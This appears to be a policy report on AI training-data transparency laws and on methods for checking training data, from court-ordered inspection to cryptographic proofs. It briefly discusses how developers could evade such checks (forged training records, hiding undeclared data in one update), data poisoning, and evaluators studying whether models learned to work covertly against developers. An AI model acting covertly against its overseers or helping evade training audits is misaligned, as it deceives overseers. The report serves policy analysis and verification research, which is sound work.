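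In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies reveal their formulas. According to Musser, this is the only time a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publishing a secret destroys all its value, so the government must always pay. The other applied the *Penn Central* balancing test, which considers how much value the owner loses, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the character of the government's action.

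xAI relies on both approaches. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, considers the first a long shot. He explains that xAI claims a secret in its judgments about which datasets to use and how to use them. AB 2013 doesn't ask for those judgments. A company that had invented a better way to filter web pages could disclose that it filters them without explaining how.

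The balancing test also causes difficulties for xAI. The company's strongest argument is that the law covers models released before it existed. Musk launched xAI in 2023 and California enacted the law in September 2024, so the company can say it built its first models, though not its later ones, without expecting to describe their data. Hattingh adds that California already makes companies disclose the chemicals in products such as cleaning fluids and cookware, and that nobody had a settled right to secrecy about AI data when xAI began.

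xAI's own conduct weakens its case further. It has posted a Californian summary that names broad groups of data, and EU summaries for two models. Whatever it disclosed there is no longer secret. It can still argue, as it did in its September brief, that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. That would be a fair complaint if California demanded the name of an unusual archive, though not if the state accepts "public internet data".

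Tobacco formulas are closer to a filtering recipe than to anything in OpenAI's summary. Musser concludes that legislators take a greater legal risk as they ask for more detail, so the summaries most useful to outsiders are also the easiest to challenge. He suggests giving companies a way to claim compensation, such as the arbitration that the Supreme Court accepted in *Monsanto*, so that a court has less reason to strike down the whole law. He also suggests regulating what AI systems do instead of relying so heavily on disclosure. A limit on discriminatory decisions, for example, wouldn't require a company to reveal its data.

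### Do summaries make developers accountable?

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, argue that disclosure laws often require information that can't achieve the laws' goals. They distinguish documents about data from access to the data. Both AB 2013 and the EU template require only documents, but an artist who suspects infringement needs at least a yes-or-no answer about whether a dataset contains her drawing. The closest either law comes to this is the Commission's non-binding recommendation that developers answer questions about domains.

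Shen and colleagues also doubt that regulators can tell whether a summary is accurate. Nobody can tell from a model's answers how much its developer paid the people who labelled its data, or whether the developer obtained consent, so regulators may have to wait for a contractor or data seller to complain. A lawsuit can reveal far more than a developer's own summary, as the book authors' case against Anthropic did.

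Their last objection is that publishing information may not change anyone's behaviour. They compare the summaries to nutrition labels, and cite research suggesting that most people find mandatory disclosures neither understandable nor useful. There is no good evidence yet that a developer has dropped a source or paid an author because it had to publish a summary. The European rule has been enforceable only since August, so it is early to expect such evidence.

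*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that even detailed summaries wouldn't explain why a developer included something or how anyone could object. For example, outsiders don't know how companies' crawlers choose which pages to collect, and research on crawlers has found that such choices can favour older, well-linked English-language sites. Developers also tend to describe their data afterwards as the result of an orderly plan, when they often made decisions as they went along.

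A company's reasons for choosing its training data matter to someone studying bias, but they are much less useful to an artist who wants to know whether the company copied her drawing. Reasons are also harder to verify than the contents of the data. A company could write a persuasive but false account of why it chose its sources, and a regulator would have trouble disproving it.

The critics are right about most of the documents published so far, but much of the problem is that developers have left out information the European form already requires. If the AI Office insisted on domain names, a photographer could look for her website in the list. Definite answers would also help, because a whistleblower or a court could show that a company's claim to have removed illegal material is false, but could hardly disprove a statement that it "may" have done so. The AI Office could demand both changes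 without a new law.

Orr's proposal would need new legislation, and in the United States it would face a harder legal fight than AB 2013 has. xAI says its trade secret consists of the reasons behind its choice of data. A law that made developers publish those reasons would give xAI the specific complaint that Judge Bernal couldn't find in its current case.

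## Can training data be checked without being published?

A developer that won't publish its training data can still let a few people search it. It can also answer questions about the data, or prove something about it without showing it to anyone. No single method suits every purpose, because an author wants to know whether a company used her book, a regulator wants to know whether the public summary is true, and a safety researcher wants to know whether the data explains a model's odd behaviour.

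| Method | Who sees the data | What it can establish | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Court-ordered inspection** | The claimants' lawyers and experts | Whether the data the developer hands over contains particular works | Both sides |
| **Documents for regulators** | Officials, who usually get a description | Whether the public summary matches internal records | Developer and taxpayers |
| **Certification** | A certifying body | Whether the developer had permission to use the works | Developer |
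| **Private index** | Nobody outside the company | Whether the indexed data contains a given text | Developer |
| **Embedded evaluators** | A small outside team | How training may have shaped a model's behaviour | Developer or the evaluators' donors |
| **Cryptographic checks** | A trusted verifier, or nobody | Whether the declared data produced the weights | Mostly the developer |

### Inspection under court order

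In 2024, as part of a lawsuit, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine its training data for the first time. Futurism reported that representatives of Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Paul Tremblay would do so in a secure room at the company's San Francisco headquarters, on a computer with no internet connection. A federal magistrate judge adopted the terms, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

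In the New York Times case, OpenAI let the newspapers' lawyers and experts search its data on two virtual machines that it hosted. After more than 150 hours of searching, the lawyers told the court in November 2024 that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not its file names and folders, so the lawyers could no longer use it to trace where the company had used the newspapers' articles. OpenAI blamed a settings change the newspapers had requested. Whoever was at fault, claimants who search on a developer's machines depend on the developer to preserve their work.

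Direct searches are much better evidence than guesses from a model's answers, but the public may never learn the results. OpenAI can mark material "attorneys' eyes only," which keeps it even from the lawyers' own clients. The two sides were still arguing over its use of that label in July 2025, when Magistrate Judge Ona Wang issued an order on it in *Authors Guild v. OpenAI Inc* (2025). That month she did reject some claims of secrecy, refusing to seal parts of filings about ChatGPT's training methods, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Shield ‘Sensitive’ Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025).

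Wang later ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs of its models' output, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. Claimants can use such logs to find material the models repeated, but not to identify everything they learned from. Claimants also see only what the developer hands over as its training data. A judge can punish a company for hiding some of it, but only if someone notices. Only people who can afford a lawsuit and have enough evidence to start one can check training data this way.

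### Regulators and certifying bodies

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data and to keep technical documentation, which the AI Office can ask to see. The documentation must describe where the data came from and how the developer selected and cleaned it. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless the model poses a systemic risk. Keeping the documentation should add little work, because a well-run company already has such records.

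Officials could compare this documentation with the public summary and find, for example, that a company had left its main web domains out of the summary. But the developer writes both documents, so both may omit the same information. The AI Office can demand more information and fine a company for a false answer, if it has enough staff to detect one. An author gains little from this process because she can't see the documentation.

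A certifying body could examine the data itself. *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*, a 2026 law review article by Matulionyte, considers a proposal for developers to show their datasets in confidence to a body that would check whether they had cleared the rights. Matulionyte notes that the US Food and Drug Administration already handles companies' secrets under strict confidentiality rules.

She thinks this could work for a small dataset with clear licences, but not for billions of items scraped from the web. The certifier would often have to find out who wrote a work, whether copyright had expired, and who owned the rights now. Existing licence records are often incomplete or wrong. A model sold worldwide might also need clearance under several countries' laws, and only a court could finally decide whether an exception such as fair use applied. The developer would pay for all this and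 probably pass the cost on to customers.

Matulionyte would instead let developers choose from an agreed list of methods, as long as their choice gave authors enough information to enforce or license their rights. Authors could complain to an authority if it didn't. People who assemble datasets would have to record the source and licence of each item where they reasonably could, which would make later certification much cheaper. In return, developers that followed the rules could buy licences in bulk and would face limited liability for mistakes. This addresses the fear of lawsuits behind much of the secrecy, although authors would give up some of their claims to damages.

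### A private index

Matulionyte would allow developers, as one option, to answer authors' questions on request. A developer could do this with a searchable index like the one researchers built for Olmo 3, but keep it on its own servers and return only yes or no. A frontier company could easily afford to build one.

If a company confirmed that it had trained on a book, that would be strong evidence, because it has little reason to say so falsely. A denial would be weaker evidence, because the company might have indexed only part of its data, or a search for exact text might have missed an altered copy. A competitor could also send thousands of queries to work out which sources the company uses, so the company would need to limit queries and perhaps ask for proof of ownership. OpenAI objected to a Californian proposal for answers of this kind, which suggests that the main obstacle isn't technical.

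### What came of the September pledges

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic then named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work, and that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate.

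The companies and evaluators then disagreed about publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and one idea was to have company staff watch them work.

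Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with decided for themselves what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from the non-profit METR had started working inside the company. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk evaluators. Their access excludes, among other things, customer data, legally privileged conversations and the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can redact passages in a few categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

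Anthropic compares this to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice. He thinks six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with what the company produces.

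OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators may see training data, source code and unfinished models, depending on what each evaluation needs. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that they get less than Anthropic's employee-level access, which Altman had promised to match.

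Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to work covertly against their developers, which they need training data to answer. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

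Both companies have therefore kept part of their promise within about two months. But the evaluators are there to study safety, and nobody has asked them to check a training-data summary or look for an author's book. If they found a false disclosure, the redaction rules would affect how much they could say about it.

### Testing whether the data produced the model

Cryptography could make such checks less dependent on a company's word. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can reconstruct a long document from its hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of its training data while keeping the data private, and an inspector who sees the data years later can confirm that it hasn't changed.

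The hash doesn't show that the developer trained the model on those files. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set out a way to test this, which they called Proof-of-Training-Data. Before training, the developer hashes each document, joins the hashes together with a random number, and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, r is the random number, and ∘ means joining one item to the next. A publicly known program uses the seed, s, to generate the model's starting weights and the order of its training documents. Changing one character of any document changes both the starting weights and the order.

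The seed protects against forgery. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes cheats who claim a different series of training batches that leads to the same final weights, so that the model seems both to have and not to have trained on some documents. A cheat can't design documents to push the weights in a chosen direction, because changing the documents also changes the order in which the model reads them.

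During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at regular intervals. Afterwards it gives a verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints. The verifier recomputes the seed, then tests whether each segment of data really led to the next checkpoint. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and then partly forgets it. Choi and colleagues measure this for a document d and a checkpoint W as

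M(d, W) = average loss on unused text − loss on d,

where loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts. M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model read the document. If the developer invented the checkpoint or skipped the document, there will usually be no jump. The verifier can test 1 per cent of the documents, measure how far the weights moved between checkpoints, and repeat the training for any segment that looks suspicious.

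Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. They could detect two training runs spliced together, invented checkpoints, and data that the developer claimed to have used but hadn't. The tests used 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training, not counting any repeated segments.

Secret additions are harder to find, because a verifier can't test a document it doesn't know about. When the researchers added 5 per cent of undeclared computer code to one segment, the weights moved noticeably further, and repeating the segment confirmed the addition. But they concede that the method misses modest additions to a few segments, so it can't yet detect copyright violations or planted faults.

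Repeating randomly chosen segments of a training run is likely to catch cheating only if the cheating is widespread. Suppose a run has 100 segments and the verifier repeats five, using about 5 per cent of the original computation. The verifier has an 84 per cent chance of picking at least one altered segment if the developer added documents to 30 of them, but only a 5 per cent chance if it added them to one. Even if the verifier picks an altered segment, a small addition may be hard to detect, because small variations in the hardware cause identical training runs to end with slightly different weights.

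The verifier in this scheme sees all the company's secrets and needs hardware similar to the developer's. The seed also has to come from data that exists before training starts, so the protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily in post-training.

Hashes could also improve a private index. Choi and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, in which the developer hashes the documents' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one hash is left, which it publishes. To prove that a corpus of a billion documents contains a particular document, the developer needs to reveal only about 30 other hashes. This would stop a company from changing its index after an author complained, though it wouldn't reveal a book that the company had left out from the start.

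### A running record of the training

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves most of the work to the developer. Software runs alongside the training and writes a signed record of every update. Each record contains a hash of the data and a fingerprint of the weights before and after the update. The fingerprint at the end of one update has to match the one at the start of the next, which makes it difficult to slip in extra training between them. The software also replays a random sample of updates to check that the recorded data produced the recorded change. A verifier can later ask whether the developer used a particular document.

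They tested the system on models of up to 2 billion weights. For the largest, training took at most 19 per cent longer and used at most 11 per cent more memory. Replaying 1 per cent of updates was enough to catch almost every attempt to add, remove or swap data in the amounts that poisoning usually needs.

In those tests, the researchers spread the changes evenly over the training. If the software replays each update with a probability of 1 per cent, it has a 99 per cent chance of replaying at least one of 500 dishonest updates, but only a 1 per cent chance of catching the dishonest update if there is just one. A developer that could fit its undeclared documents into one update would therefore probably avoid detection, unless the verifier had more updates replayed.

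The practical version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's machines, and assumes that the developer can't forge its behaviour. That assumption is much harder to rely on when the developer is a company with a frontier model and a strong motive to cheat.

### Proofs that keep the data hidden

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that it ran a training program on data matching a published hash, without showing the verifier the data or the weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) warns that such a proof still exposes the training method, which is often a trade secret too.

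ZkAudit may be the most useful version for disclosure. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that the developer first commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then ask questions about the hidden data and weights and receive answers with proofs. These questions could in principle include an author's question about her book.

These proofs take a lot of computation because the developer has to prove the arithmetic as well as do it. *zkDL* (2023) proved one training update in under a second for a network of 10 million weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites much slower results for ZkAudit and another system, Kaizen. The table compares these systems with the checks that don't use zero-knowledge proofs.

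| Method | What it checks | Weights in the model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choi and colleagues** | Signs that the declared data produced the checkpoints | 124 million | 1.3% of training |
| **Liu and Sharma** | A signed record of every update | 2 billion | Up to 19% more training time |
| ***zkDL*** | One update | 10 million | Under 1 second |
| **ZkAudit** | One update | 3.5 million | 328 seconds |
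| **Kaizen** | One update | 10 million | 882 seconds |
| **Liang and colleagues** | The finished model's score on chosen text | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

The times aren't directly comparable because the networks differ in design. The GPT-2 run in the first row took 18,000 updates. Proving them at Kaizen's speed would take about six months, assuming a GPT-2 update takes no longer to prove than an update to a network a twelfth of its size.

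Fine-tuning is more manageable because a developer can freeze most of the weights and train a small addition. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds per update, or roughly two days for 10,000 updates. A laptop could check the final proof in a fifth of a second.

Liang and colleagues reach 13 billion weights by proving how well the finished model predicts text instead of proving its training. The developer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses the text, and the developer proves the result. This could let an author run a membership test on a closed model without seeing the weights, although the test would still be as unreliable as before. Liang and colleagues also calculated their times by measuring parts of the calculation separately, on artificial inputs, and adding the results.

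### Did the developer use anything else?

A developer could train a model on pirated books, then commit to a clean dataset, continue training the model on it honestly and pass every test. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, raises the concern that a developer could train first on its own scraped data and then on the trust's. Proofs of fine-tuning have the same weakness. *ZKPROV* (2025) can prove that an answer came from a model trained on an authorised dataset, but it was tested on a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on 800 medical examples. The proof covers those examples but not the far larger dataset Meta used to train the original model.

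A proof that no other data was used must start from the random initial weights and cover every update. A full zero-knowledge proof could do this, but it would take too much computation to be practical at frontier scale. Methods that need less computation check only a sample of the training, so they could miss an addition as small as the 250 documents that were enough to poison a model in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

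Even a complete proof would cover only the files with the published hash. It wouldn't show who wrote them, whether the owners had agreed to their use, or whether another model had produced them after training on stolen books, so someone would still have to examine the contents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a trusted AI system could do this kind of work on sensitive data and release only a harmless conclusion, and estimates that it would take one to four years to develop. Such a system could read far more than any human inspector, but it would need to resist text written to mislead it.

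A company might also certify one model and sell another. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a particular answer came from a committed model, which could link the product to the certificate. These proofs would require extra computation for every answer a customer wanted to check.

### When secrecy should give way

Confidential checks may reveal something the public needs to know, but the developer may call it a trade secret. In the Lawfare article *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) examined bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois that would make developers publish their safety protocols. The bills let companies redact trade secrets, but none gave the state a clear way to challenge the redactions.

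He proposed that a company lose this right where the public needs the information to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks. Companies would also send their redactions, with reasons, to the state's attorney general. If the attorney general objected, the company could argue its case or suggest another way to convey the information. He wants legislators to act before companies come to expect secrecy.

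Hattingh was writing about safety protocols, but training data sometimes raises the same issue. If a developer claimed to have removed dangerous biology from its corpus, the public might need to know how well the filter worked, even if the method was valuable. His exception wouldn't help a novelist, whose complaint isn't about catastrophe. The review procedure would help in both cases because an official could reject a weak claim of secrecy without publishing the data. Companies could still object that even an honest official may misjudge what a competitor could learn.

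None of these checks is likely to uncover a dataset that the developer never declared, but the engineers who loaded it would know about it. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, and a false summary should count as a breach. California's labour code protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. Neither rule was written with private evaluators in mind.

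In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. A company needs to stop employees from passing its secrets to whoever asks, but a law could protect staff who report a false disclosure to approved evaluators, and require those evaluators to keep everything else confidential.
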